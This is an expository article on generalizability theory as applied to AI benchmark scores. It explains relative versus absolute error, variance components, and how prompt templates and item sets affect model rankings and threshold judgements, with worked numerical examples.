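# Relative and absolute error in benchmark scores: ranking models and judging a model against a threshold

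## Two uses of a benchmark score, and the terms needed to tell them apart

A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems, or requests the model should refuse, that researchers give an AI model to measure what it can do. The result is usually a single number, often the percentage of tasks the model got right. People compare this score with other models' scores to decide which model is better, or with a threshold they set beforehand to decide whether the model is good enough or safe enough, regardless of how other models scored.

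Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, describes a typical comparison in language model research. A new method scores 7.4 on MT-Bench where the old one scored 7.2, or raises the share of contests won on AlpacaEval from 31.8% to 34.5%, and its developers call it an improvement. Both benchmarks are sets of prompts on which another language model judges the answers. A hospital that will deploy a model only if it answers at least 90% of a list of medication questions correctly is judging the model against a threshold, not ranking it against other models.

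Measurement errors affect these decisions differently. A test that is ten points too hard for every model doesn't change the ranking, but it may fail a model that deserved to pass. A test whose wording suits one developer's models can distort both the ranking and the pass-or-fail decisions. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics developed in educational testing, distinguishes these two kinds of error.

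### Three models, two templates

Three hypothetical models, A, B and C, answer the same benchmark questions. Each question is placed in a prompt template, the fixed wording that surrounds it, such as "Answer with a single letter". With template 1, the models score 70, 65 and 60. Another team running the same benchmark might have chosen template 2, and the table shows two possible results.

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2, shared shift | Template 2, interaction |
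|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 62 |
| B | 65 | 55 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 68 |
| Average | 65 | 55 | 65 |

In the shared-shift column, every model scores ten points lower under template 2 than under template 1. A still leads B by five and B still leads C by five, so anyone who wants the best model picks A under either template. But if models must reach a fixed score, or cut-off, of 62, two pass under template 1 and none under template 2.

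In the interaction column, the average stays at 65 even though the order has reversed, with C now best and A worst. At a cut-off of 64, A and B pass under template 1, and B and C pass under template 2.

An interaction can harm both decisions, while a shared shift can harm only the comparison with a fixed level. If template 2 had given 67, 65 and 63, that would also be an interaction, but the models would have kept the same order and only the gaps between them would have shrunk. Similarly, a ten-point shift in this example would not matter for a cut-off of 40.

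A shared shift is sure to leave rankings unchanged only if all the models took the test in the same form. Suppose, in the shared-shift case, that the testers gave A template 2 and C template 1. Both models would score 60, and A's ten-point lead would disappear.

### Names for the parts

The **object of measurement** is whatever the test is meant to score. Here it is the AI model, written m in formulas; the educational literature writes p, for person. The choice depends on the question, and studies involving language models differ in what they choose. Anand takes the AI system as the object and notes that earlier applications to language models took the test item instead, and so answered a question about the quality of annotation. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), the object is the patient. Language models do the rating, so differences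 between them, which a leaderboard is meant to measure, count as error.

A **facet** is a feature of the test that could have been different, and a **condition** is one particular value of it. For example, template 1 is one condition of the template facet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, lists the usual sources of variation: the prompt format, randomness in a model's output, disagreement among the people or models that grade the answers, and the selection of items. The benchmark itself can also be a facet, as in *AI Cartography* (2026), which treats six benchmarks as the conditions because a model's rank can change from one benchmark to the next.

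A design is **crossed** when every model is tested under the same conditions. The table above is crossed because all three models are tested with both templates. In a **nested** design, each model gets its own set of items, so the shift is no longer shared and doesn't cancel when models are compared.

The **universe score** is a model's average score over all the conditions one would accept as a fair test. The idea comes from *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972). In a passage that *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes, Cronbach and colleagues note that an observed score is only one of many that would have served the same purpose, and that the ideal would be something like "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations".

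If the two templates in the table were the only acceptable ones, each model's universe score would be its average over the two. In the shared-shift case, the universe scores are 65, 60 and 55. Only A should pass the cut-off of 62, but B also passes under template 1, and A fails under template 2. In the interaction case, the universe scores are 66, 65 and 64. All three models should pass the cut-off of 64, but C fails under template 1 and A fails under template 2. A also leads C by ten points under template 1 but by only two in universe score.

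Real universes are larger than that, and nobody can run all of a benchmark's possible items and wordings, so the universe score must be estimated. Someone must also decide what belongs in the universe. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, hold that no definition of what counts as repeating a measurement is universally correct, and that the investigator must choose one based on the intended use of the scores. Anand reports results for two universes of judges, one of nine that includes a deliberately weak judge and one of six current models, because the answer depends on which judges are included.

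### A score as a sum

The theory writes each score as a sum of effects. For model m under template t,

$$X_{mt} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_t + \nu_{mt}$$

The score equals the grand mean, plus the amount by which this model's universe score lies above or below that mean, plus the template's **main effect**, $\nu_t$, plus the **interaction**, $\nu_{mt}$. The main effect is the shared shift, the amount by which the template raises or lowers all models' scores alike. The interaction is whatever remains, the amount by which a template raises or lowers one model's score more than the others'. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) sets out the same model for persons and items, using different letters.

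If the two templates are again treated as the whole universe, the grand mean in the shared-shift case is 60. A's 70 under template 1 is 60 + 5 + 5 + 0, where the first 5 is A's effect, the second is the effect of the easier template, and the 0 is the interaction. C's 50 under template 2 is 60 − 5 − 5 + 0. In the interaction case the grand mean is 65, and A's 70 under template 1 is 65 + 1 + 0 + 4. Under template 2 the interaction term is −4, so A scores 62.

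Subtraction shows why the two decisions part company. The difference between A and C under one template is

$$X_{At} - X_{Ct} = (\nu_A - \nu_C) + (\nu_{At} - \nu_{Ct})$$

The grand mean and the template's main effect stand in both scores and drop out. The true difference between the models is left, along with the interactions. Now compare A with a cut-off, written $\lambda$:

$$X_{At} - \lambda = (\mu + \nu_A - \lambda) + \nu_t + \nu_{At}$$

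The bracket is the distance of A's universe score from the cut-off, which is what we want to know. The template's main effect does not cancel here, because it shifts A's score but not the cut-off. In the theory, relative error is the error in a model's standing among the models tested, and absolute error is the error in its score as an estimate of its universe score.

Percentages cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a template that lowers most models' scores by ten points cannot do the same to a model that scores 4, and the difference goes into the interaction term. For questions marked right or wrong, Stanford AIMS Lab therefore adds up the effects on the log-odds scale, which has no upper or lower limit. The log-odds of a correct answer are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

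The interaction term also includes chance variation. With only one score per model and template, a real interaction between the two can't be distinguished from chance. Separating them requires repeated runs, and each run must produce a new response. Anand had every judge grade every answer three times and at first found no chance variation, because the gateway that carried the requests had been storing replies and 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte copies.

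### Estimating how large each effect is

A single template's effect matters less than how much such effects vary from template to template. The variance of each kind of effect is a **variance component**: $\sigma^2(m)$ for models, $\sigma^2(t)$ for templates, $\sigma^2(mt)$ for the interaction. Added together they make up the total variance of a single score. The usual way to estimate them from a crossed table is the analysis of variance. It yields a mean square for the rows (how far the models' averages spread), one for the columns, and one for what neither rows nor columns account for. Interaction inflates the first two, so one subtracts it and then divides by the number of scores behind each average:

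$$\hat\sigma^2(m) = \frac{MS(m) - MS(mt)}{n_t}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2(t) = \frac{MS(t) - MS(mt)}{n_m}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2(mt) = MS(mt)$$

where $n_t$ is the number of templates and $n_m$ the number of models. These are Brennan's estimators, and they treat the models and templates at hand as random samples from larger sets. Brennan concedes that this is seldom if ever literally true and calls it a useful idealization.

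For the shared-shift case the mean squares are 50, 150 and 0, which gives components of 25 for models, 50 for templates and 0 for the interaction. For the interaction case they are 2, 0 and 32, so the interaction component is 32 and the models component is (2 − 32)/2, or −15. A variance cannot be negative. Negative estimates come from sampling error or from a statistical model that does not fit, and Shavelson and Webb report that Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing them with zero. With the models component set to zero, the interaction table gives no evidence of a lasting difference between A, B and C, though someone who had seen only template 1 would have been sure of a ranking.

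A table this small can only illustrate the arithmetic. Shavelson and Webb call the instability of these estimates the "Achilles heel" of the theory. They cite simulations by Smith with two facets, in which the components for the facets became stable only with at least eight conditions of each, and the component for the object of measurement was still imprecise with fewer than about 800 observations. The number of components also grows quickly as facets are added. Crossing models with items and judges gives seven, and the depression study, which crossed patients with four facets, had 31.

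### Where the distinction comes from

Classical test theory split a score into a true score and a single error term. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam later developed generalizability theory, which separates that error into components. Brennan and Liao (2020) note in *Generalizability Theory References* that most researchers date the theory from the group's 1972 monograph, although the research behind it was done mainly in the 1960s. According to Brennan, technical reports from 1960 and 1961 already contained the essentials of the theory for a single score.

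The classical theory also could not separate relative from absolute error. It assumed that alternative versions of a test are equally difficult on average, which rules out a shift shared by all scores. This became a problem when educators began to judge pupils against a fixed standard of mastery. Samuel Livingston proposed a coefficient for such judgements in 1972, within the classical theory. In 1977 Brennan and Michael Kane proposed an index of dependability that counts differences in difficulty as error. According to the manual of Lertap, a program for analysing tests, the two are equal if all items are equally difficult, and otherwise Brennan and Kane's is lower.

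Educators call the two uses of a score norm-referenced and criterion-referenced. In a **norm-referenced** test, such as a competition for ten scholarships, a performance gets its meaning from how others performed on the same test, as Dziuban and Vickery (1973) explain in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*. A **criterion-referenced** test, such as a driving test, compares the individual with an established standard. Criterion-referenced testing owes much to a 1963 article by Robert Glaser of the University of Pittsburgh. According to ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, Glaser had tested bomber-crew trainees during the Second World War with methods designed mainly to compare them with one another, and later questioned whether such methods suited teaching that had succeeded.

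A criterion-referenced reading does not strictly need a cut-off. "This model solves about 65% of problems of this kind" is a claim about a level, and a shared shift in scores can make it false even if no cut-off has been set. Shavelson and Webb apply the term "criterion-referenced" to interpretations of scores rather than to tests. This suits AI benchmarks well, because the same result is often read both as a rank and as a level. B's score of 65 under template 1 is second out of three, and it also passes a cut-off of 62.

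## Relative and absolute error on a single set of items

A benchmark score is an average over many items, and the number of items largely determines how large the relative and absolute errors are likely to be. In the simplest case, every model answers the same items once, under the same prompt template. Brennan derives both errors for this case with people taking a test, and the same algebra applies to models.

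### From one question to a whole set

Model m's score on item i is the same kind of sum as its score under a template:

$$X_{mi} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_{mi}$$

$\nu_i$ is item i's main effect, positive if the item is easy, and $\nu_{mi}$ is its interaction with model m. On a right-or-wrong question, $X_{mi}$ is 1 or 0.

A benchmark score is the mean of $n_i$ such results. With a capital I for the whole set of items, it is

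$$X_{mI} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_I + \nu_{mI}$$

$\nu_I$ is the average of the item effects in the set, which is positive if the set happens to be easy. The last term, $\nu_{mI}$, is the average of model m's interactions, which is positive if the set happens to suit m.

Suppose the developers drew a second set of questions from the same source, then a third, and so on. Measurement specialists call such sets randomly parallel forms. Each has its own $\nu_I$ and $\nu_{mI}$, and a model's universe score, $\mu_m = \mu + \nu_m$, is its average over all of them. The variance of a mean of uncorrelated quantities is the variance of one of them divided by how many there are, so

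$$\sigma^2(I) = \frac{\sigma^2(i)}{n_i}, \qquad \sigma^2(mI) = \frac{\sigma^2(mi)}{n_i}$$

Nothing divides the component for models, because a longer test does not bring the models' universe scores closer together.

Ten questions about the same passage reduce the error less than ten uncorrelated questions would, because a model that misreads the passage will tend to miss all ten.

### Two errors from one sum

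Absolute error is the observed score minus the universe score:

$$\Delta_m = X_{mI} - \mu_m = (\mu + \nu_m + \nu_I + \nu_{mI}) - (\mu + \nu_m) = \nu_I + \nu_{mI}$$

A score can therefore miss its target because the set was easy or hard for everyone, or because it happened to favour or disfavour this model. Both effects add to the variance:

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \frac{\sigma^2(i) + \sigma^2(mi)}{n_i}$$

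In a ranking, a score matters only by its distance from the scores of the others. Brennan measures that distance from the group's mean on the same items, $\mu_I$. Over the whole population of models, the model effects and the interactions average to zero, so $\mu_I = \mu + \nu_I$. Model m's observed distance from the group is then $X_{mI} - \mu_I = \nu_m + \nu_{mI}$, while its true distance is $\mu_m - \mu = \nu_m$. Relative error is the first minus the second:

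$$\delta_m = (X_{mI} - \mu_I) - (\mu_m - \mu) = \nu_{mI}, \qquad \sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2(mi)}{n_i}$$

The item effect $\nu_I$ cancels because it is in every model's score, and so in the group's mean. It also cancels on a real leaderboard with ten models, even though the interactions there will not average to exactly zero.

As with templates, subtracting one model's score from another's gives the same result without a group mean. When A and B are scored on the same items, the gap between their scores is their true difference plus $\nu_{AI} - \nu_{BI}$.

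Suppose A's universe score is 72 and B's is 68. The set raises every model's score by one point because it is easy, and it also raises A's by another 1.5 points and lowers B's by half a point. A scores 74.5 and B scores 68.5. Their absolute errors are 2.5 and 0.5, their relative errors are 1.5 and −0.5, and the gap between them is 6 points instead of 4. If the set had been hard enough to lower every score by ten points, both scores would have been much too low, but the gap would still have been 6.

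The error in the gap is the difference of two uncorrelated interactions, each with variance $\sigma^2(\delta)$, so its variance is $2\sigma^2(\delta)$. From this, Anand derives a minimum detectable difference of $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2(\delta)}$. If the errors are roughly normal, the scores of two equally good models will differ by more than this only 5% of the time.

Comparing one model's scores on two different sets, I and J, is another matter. The model's own effect cancels, but the two sets' difficulties do not:

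$$X_{AI} - X_{AJ} = (\nu_I - \nu_J) + (\nu_{AI} - \nu_{AJ})$$

If a developer replaces leaked questions with new ones and retests the same model, the difference between the two scores has variance $2\sigma^2(\Delta)$. The developer should therefore expect the score to change by about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma(\Delta)$.

### Why classical test theory has only one error

Under the classical assumption that forms are equally hard, $\mu_I$ is the same for every set, so $\sigma^2(I)$ is zero and $\sigma^2(\Delta)$ equals $\sigma^2(\delta)$.

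Later work relaxed the assumption. Lee and Harris describe "essentially tau-equivalent" forms, on which a person's true scores may differ by a constant that is the same for everyone, so one form can be harder than another. They still describe the error in classical reliability coefficients as inherently relative, because these coefficients are based, directly or indirectly, on correlations between forms, and adding a constant to everyone's score doesn't change a correlation.

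### The two indices

An error of two points may be trivial among models that spread over forty points and serious among models that spread over three. Both indices therefore compare the error with the spread of the models' universe scores. The generalizability coefficient uses relative error, and the dependability index uses absolute error:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(m)}{\sigma^2(m) + \sigma^2(\delta)}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2(m)}{\sigma^2(m) + \sigma^2(\Delta)}$$

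Both coefficients run from 0 to 1 and have the same numerator. The denominator of Φ is that of the generalizability coefficient plus $\sigma^2(I)$, which cannot be negative, so Φ never exceeds the generalizability coefficient. The two are equal only if all items are equally hard on average, or if the models don't differ at all, in which case both are zero.

The symbol $E\rho^2$ refers to the expected squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores, which the coefficient approximates. The coefficient also approximates the correlation between the same models' scores on two different sets of items. Φ has neither interpretation, because its denominator is the mean squared distance of scores from $\mu$, the average over all items and not just those in the test. An unusually easy or hard set of items therefore shifts every score relative to $\mu$.

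The gap between the two indices depends on what the conditions are. Brennan reworks blood-pressure data that Llabre and colleagues published in 1988, in which 40 people had their pressure taken three times each in a laboratory, at home and at work. The conditions here are repeated readings, and one reading is about as "hard" as the next. For systolic pressure in the laboratory, the variance components were 125.33 for people, 0.89 for readings and 22.57 for the interaction, which gives a single reading a coefficient of 0.85 and a Φ of 0.84. At home the interaction rose to 228.84, and both indices fell to about 0.38. Almost all the error was in the interaction, so it affected ranking people and judging them against a threshold about equally. Test questions vary more than readings do, since some are much harder than others.

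### The coefficient and Cronbach's alpha

Many people have met the generalizability coefficient under another name. With Brennan's analysis-of-variance estimates in place of the true components, it reduces to

$$E\hat\rho^2 = \frac{[MS(m) - MS(mi)]/n_i}{[MS(m) - MS(mi)]/n_i + MS(mi)/n_i} = 1 - \frac{MS(mi)}{MS(m)}$$

The mean square for items appears nowhere. Cronbach's alpha, probably the best-known reliability statistic in the social sciences, is

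$$\alpha = \frac{n_i}{n_i - 1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_X^2}\right)$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of the models' marks on item i, and $s_X^2$ is the variance of their total marks. In terms of mean squares, $s_X^2$ is $n_i MS(m)$ and the sum of the item variances is $MS(m) + (n_i - 1)MS(mi)$. Putting these into the formula gives $1 - MS(mi)/MS(m)$ again. For right-or-wrong items the same number goes by the name KR-20.

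Adding the same bonus to every model's mark on one item changes neither that item's variance nor the variance of the totals, so the formula gives the same alpha. Alpha therefore measures how well a benchmark ranks models, and it may be close to 1 even if the whole set is too easy.

Brennan restricts the equality to this design and to the estimates, not the underlying true values. Lee and Harris add that the number of items must be the number actually used. They also warn that alpha from a single sitting ignores differences between occasions, so it overstates reliability for anyone who wants to generalise over occasions too.

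### A benchmark of 500 items

An invented benchmark has 500 right-or-wrong questions, all asked under one template. On a 0-to-1 scale, the variance components for a single answer are 0.0104 for models, 0.052 for items and 0.1467 for their interaction together with chance variation. They add up to 0.2091, about the variance of right-or-wrong answers when 70% are correct (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). The standard deviation of the models' universe scores is the square root of 0.0104, or about 10 percentage points.

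Relative error variance is 0.1467/500, or 0.000293. Its square root, the relative standard error of measurement, is 0.017, or 1.7 points. For absolute error variance the item component joins in:

$$\frac{0.052 + 0.1467}{500} = 0.000397$$

The square root is 0.020, or 2.0 points. The indices are

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{0.0104}{0.0104 + 0.000293} = 0.973, \qquad \Phi = \frac{0.0104}{0.0104 + 0.000397} = 0.963$$

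The shared difficulty of the item set has a standard deviation of 1.0 point, but it raises the total standard deviation only from 1.7 to 2.0 points because the variances add. By Anand's formula, two models must differ by about 4.7 points before chance in the items and answers becomes an unlikely explanation.

The table repeats the calculation for other lengths.

| Items | Relative standard error (points) | Absolute standard error (points) | Generalizability coefficient | Φ |
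|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3 | 44.6 | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 0.780 | 0.724 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.876 | 0.840 |
| 500 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.973 | 0.963 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

The absolute error is about 16% larger than the relative error however many items the benchmark has, because the number of items divides both components. Adding items therefore reduces both errors at the same rate. This holds only in the one-facet case, not when templates or judges also vary.

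At 500 items the two indices are close, 0.973 against 0.963, but raising Φ to 0.973 would take about 677 items, 35% more. Near 1, a small difference in this kind of ratio corresponds to a large difference in the number of items needed. Brennan calculates that going from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more items, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more. He sees advantages in the signal-to-noise ratio, universe-score variance divided by error variance, which doubles when the number of items doubles. In the example it is 35 for relative error and 26 for absolute error.

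All of these figures hold for the one template the testers used. The template's effect on a particular model is part of that model's universe score, and its effect on all models is part of the mean. The 2.0 points therefore don't indicate how a model would score with different wording around the questions.

A claim about how well a model handles a kind of question has to count the choice of questions as error, even if a leaderboard uses the same 500 questions every time. If the claim is only that A got more of those 500 questions right than B, the items can be treated as fixed too, and the choice of questions contributes no error. Few people care about a model's score on those particular questions, though. Brennan notes that if every facet is fixed, there is no generalization and the error variances are zero by definition.

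### The same errors with a closer field

Both indices depend on which models took the test. Suppose only leading models are tested, and their universe scores have a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 10, while the other variance components stay the same. The standard errors remain 1.7 and 2.0 points, but the generalizability coefficient falls from 0.973 to 0.577 and Φ from 0.963 to 0.502.

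Anand saw this when he kept only ten current frontier models. Differences between them made up just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in judges' scores on three of his four item sets. He prefers the minimum detectable difference partly because it doesn't include the variance component for models. That component is hard to estimate because even a large study has far fewer models than judgments. In his data, the uncertainty interval around the detectable difference was about ±7%, while the interval around the model component was wider than the estimate of that component.

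This weakens Φ especially as a guide to levels. Φ rises when a few very weak models join the test, but whether a score of 91 is close enough to a model's universe score doesn't depend on how much other models vary. The absolute standard error, in points, is a more direct measure. Michael Kane, who introduced the dependability index with Brennan, later proposed dividing the standard error by the error that a given use can tolerate. In his example, a scale with an ounce of error is more precise than a bathroom scale needs to be, but an ounce is unacceptable on a laboratory scale for tissue samples. If the tolerance is the spread of the models, a ratio of one half corresponds to a coefficient of 0.8, the value that Anand and many others use as a minimum.

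### One name for two ratios

The names of the indices are less settled than their formulas. Brennan uses both "index of dependability" and "dependability coefficient" for Φ. *A Robust Indicator Mean-Based Method for Estimating Generalizability Theory Absolute Error* (2024) uses "G coefficient" and "global D coefficient", where D stands for dependability, although a "D study" in the same theory is a decision study. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) examines how far seven language models agree when they score the same material. It reports a "generalizability coefficient" and an "absolute dependability coefficient", and recommends the second wherever researchers apply fixed thresholds to scores. *AI Cartography* identifies its coefficient as relative by including the word in the symbol.

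Other works use the name "generalizability coefficient" for the absolute index, Φ. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes relative from absolute reliability, then calls the absolute version "the generalizability coefficient (index of dependability)". Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter uses the name for both indices. When it first splits up the variance, the chapter divides model variance by the sum of the model, item and interaction variances, and calls the result the one-facet generalizability coefficient. Because the denominator includes item variance, this ratio is Φ for a one-item test by Brennan's definitions. Later, in its section on choosing the number of items and raters, the chapter defines the generalizability coefficient with relative error only, as Brennan does, and gives no matching index for absolute error. The chapter does distinguish the two kinds of error, noting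 that a judge who marks everyone generously distorts the level of the scores but not the ranking.

The mix-up can produce wrong numbers. The chapter's section on classical test theory counts item variance as error, then presents alpha as an estimate of the same reliability, although alpha leaves item variance out. In the 500-item example, alpha would be about 0.973, while the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a longer test, turns the chapter's single-answer ratio of 0.050 into 0.963. That gap is harmless, but it can be much larger on a benchmark whose questions range from trivial to nearly impossible and where mostly the same questions are hard for every model. The variance components there might be 0.0104 for models, 0.15 for items and 0.05 for the interaction. With 100 items, the generalizability coefficient is then 0.954 and Φ is 0.839, and the absolute standard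 error is 4.5 points, twice the relative one.

Even Brennan's paper swaps the symbols for absolute and relative error variance in a passage on fixed essay prompts, although the numbers that follow are right. The surest check is the error term in the denominator. If it includes a variance component for items alone, with no model in the brackets, the ratio is a dependability index, whatever it is called.

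## Several facets at once, and when shared shifts stop cancelling

In the 500-item example, the standard errors of 1.7 and 2.0 points apply only to the template the testers used. Most readers of a benchmark score want to know how well a model answers such questions under any reasonable wording. For them, the template is a second facet, and its effects count as error. In the extended example below, templates and their interactions with models make up only 0.6% of the variance of a single answer, yet counting them doubles the absolute error.

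### Rules for any crossed design

Suppose every model answers every item under every template. One answer is then the sum

$$X_{mit} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_t + \nu_{mi} + \nu_{mt} + \nu_{it} + \nu_{mit}$$

Two of these effects are new. $\nu_{it}$ is the amount by which a template makes one particular item harder or easier for all models. For example, "Answer with a single letter" may lower every model's score on long arithmetic, because it leaves no room for working, but not on capital cities. This effect depends on both the item and the template, but it is the same for every model, so it behaves like a shared shift. $\nu_{mit}$ is everything left over, including one model's trouble with one item under one wording, and chance variation.

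A model's score is the average over $n_i$ items and $n_t$ templates. Brennan gives rules for such averages that work for any number of facets. Divide each variance component by the number of conditions of the facet in its brackets, or by the product of those numbers if there are several facets. The absolute error variance is then the sum of all components except the models' own. The relative error variance is the sum of those that have the model and at least one facet in their brackets:

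$$\sigma^2(\delta) = \frac{\sigma^2(mi)}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2(mt)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(mit)}{n_i n_t}$$

$$\sigma^2(\Delta) = \sigma^2(\delta) + \frac{\sigma^2(i)}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2(t)}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2(it)}{n_i n_t}$$

As with items alone, effects without an m in their subscript cancel when one compares models. Adding judges as a third facet would raise the number of components from 7 to 15. Of these, 14 would count towards absolute error, and 7 of those 14 would also count towards relative error.

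The table applies the rules to the invented benchmark, with 500 items and one template.

| Component | What varies | Single answer | Divide by | 500 items, one template | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2(m)$ | Models' universe scores | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.010000 | no | no |
| $\sigma^2(i)$ | Difficulty of items | 0.0500 | $n_i$ | 0.000100 | no | yes |
| $\sigma^2(t)$ | Difficulty of templates | 0.0009 | $n_t$ | 0.000900 | no | yes |
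| $\sigma^2(mi)$ | How well items suit particular models | 0.0400 | $n_i$ | 0.000080 | yes | yes |
| $\sigma^2(mt)$ | How well templates suit particular models | 0.0004 | $n_t$ | 0.000400 | yes | yes |
| $\sigma^2(it)$ | Difficulty of an item under a particular template | 0.0020 | $n_i n_t$ | 0.000004 | no | yes |
| $\sigma^2(mit)$ | The remainder, including chance | 0.1067 | $n_i n_t$ | 0.000213 | yes | yes |

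The relative error variance is 0.000693, so the relative standard error is 2.6 points. The absolute error variance is 0.001697, so the absolute standard error is 4.1 points. The generalizability coefficient is 0.0100/0.010693, or 0.935, and Φ is 0.0100/0.011697, or 0.855.

The same data could have produced the smaller errors in the one-facet example. There, each model's universe score included the template's effect on that model, so the 0.0104 for models was 0.0100 plus 0.0004. In the same way, the 0.052 for items was 0.0500 plus 0.0020, and the 0.1467 for the interaction was 0.0400 plus 0.1067. The template's main effect, 0.0009, did not appear.

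### More items or more templates

Writing another 500 questions would help very little if a developer finds an absolute error of 4.1 points too large. It would only reduce that error to 3.9 points and the relative error from 2.6 to 2.3.

In the table, the variances from the template's effect on all models and its effect on particular models are divided only by $n_t$. With one template, they stay at 0.0009 and 0.0004 however many items there are. At 500 items, they together make up 77% of the absolute error variance, and the 0.0004 alone makes up 58% of the relative error variance. Even with unlimited items, the relative error would be 2.0 points and the absolute error 3.6 points.

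Asking the original 500 questions under five templates instead gives 1.4 and 2.2 points. Comparing this with 1,000 questions under one template isn't quite fair, because it takes 2,500 answers from each model rather than 1,000. The table therefore includes a benchmark of 2,500 different questions, and a five-template design that needs no more answers than the original.

| Design | Answers per model | Relative standard error (points) | Absolute standard error (points) | Generalizability coefficient | Φ |
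|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one template | 500 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.935 | 0.855 |
| 1,000 items, one template | 1,000 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 0.948 | 0.870 |
| 2,500 items, one template | 2,500 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.956 | 0.879 |
| 500 items, each under all five templates | 2,500 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.980 | 0.954 |
| 500 items, 100 under each of five templates | 500 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.964 | 0.938 |

In the last design, the testers split the 500 items into five groups of 100 and give each group its own template. Every model still gets the same items with the same wording, so shared shifts still cancel in rankings. Lee and Harris work through the equivalent case in education, in which each rater marks a different set of essay prompts, and show that a fully crossed trial is enough to predict this design's errors. The item component becomes $\sigma^2(i) + \sigma^2(it)$ and the model-by-item component becomes $\sigma^2(mi)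 + \sigma^2(mit)$, each divided by the total number of items. The template components are divided by five instead of one. The absolute error drops from 4.1 to 2.6 points with the same number of answers.

The split design alone can't separate an item's own difficulty from its difficulty under its template. The testers would need to run a small crossed trial first to learn how large each component is.

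Brennan gives a real example of the same trade-off. In the California Assessment Program, pupils rotated through five practical science tasks, and three raters marked each pupil's answers. The raters agreed almost perfectly, but the interaction between pupils and tasks had a variance component of 0.493, larger than the 0.298 for differences between pupils. Five tasks with three raters give 15 marks per pupil and a Φ of 0.70, while ten tasks with one rater give 10 marks and a Φ of 0.80.

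The Spearman–Brown formula for longer tests also goes wrong here. For the Californian pupils, the generalizability coefficient was 0.70 with five tasks and one rater, and the formula predicts 0.82 if the number of marks doubles. Adding a second rater doubles the marks but raises the coefficient only to 0.72. The prediction is too high because the formula halves all of the error, including the part that comes from the choice of tasks, which a second rater does not reduce. On the invented benchmark, the formula predicts 0.966 for 1,000 items under one template, but the true figure is 0.948.

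The ratio between relative and absolute error is the same at any test length when items are the only facet, but it can change when there are several. Going from 500 to 2,500 items under one template cuts the relative error by 19% but the absolute error by only 10%, because the largest part of the absolute error is a shift that more items can't average away. New questions help a developer who only wants a ranking more than one who needs an accurate absolute score, though both would benefit more from varying the template.

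### Fixed and random facets

All of this treats the template as random, meaning that the one in use stands for a wider set of acceptable templates. But a company that has already built a product around one prompt only wants to know how the models do with that prompt, so for this company the template is a fixed facet.

When a facet is fixed, Brennan's rules change slightly. A component counts as error only if it includes at least one random facet, and components that include the model but no random facet become part of the universe-score variance. With the template fixed and the items random, $\sigma^2(mt)/n_t$ moves from the error to the universe-score variance, because a model that does well with this template is better for the company's purpose. The template's main effect drops out of the calculation, since it is now part of the mean.

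The universe-score variance is then 0.0104, as in the one-facet example, and the indices are again 0.973 and 0.963. Those figures are correct for a claim about that one template. But anyone who computes a standard error from a single run over many items gets them, whatever claim they intend to make.

Brennan's essay example shows the same change. A researcher measures writing ability with three essay prompts and two raters. With both facets random, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74 and Φ is 0.68. If she cares only about those three prompts, the coefficients rise to 0.88 and 0.86 on the same data. Brennan swaps the two error symbols in this passage. The sum that includes the raters' main effect is the absolute error, as his later rules and Lee and Harris confirm.

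Fixing the prompts moves 0.05 from the relative error variance to the universe-score variance, which rises from 0.25 to 0.30, so their sum stays at 0.34. Brennan writes that the sum of universe-score variance and absolute error variance is also constant, but in his own figures it falls from 0.37 with random prompts to 0.35 with fixed ones. The difference of 0.02 is the variance from the prompts' main effect, which becomes part of the mean when the prompts are fixed.

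So a high coefficient may only mean that the claim is narrow. Measurement specialists call this the reliability–validity paradox: standardising a test makes its results more repeatable and can make them less informative about anything outside the test. Michael Kane explained it with generalizability theory in 1982, and Brennan writes his explanation as a product. Applied to the invented benchmark, it reads

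$$\underbrace{\frac{0.0100}{0.010693}}_{0.935} = \underbrace{\frac{0.0104}{0.010693}}_{0.973} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.0100}{0.0104}}_{0.962}$$

The coefficient for the fixed template is 0.973, and the squared correlation between models' universe scores under that template and their universe scores over all templates is 0.962.

If templates suited some models much better than others, with $\sigma^2(mt)$ at 0.0036 instead of 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 6 points), the coefficient for the fixed template would rise from 0.973 to 0.979, because the models would be further apart under that template. The squared correlation would fall to 0.735 and the coefficient for templates in general to 0.720. A leaderboard that always used the same wording would look slightly more reliable, but its ranking would be a much poorer guide to how the models compare under any other wording.

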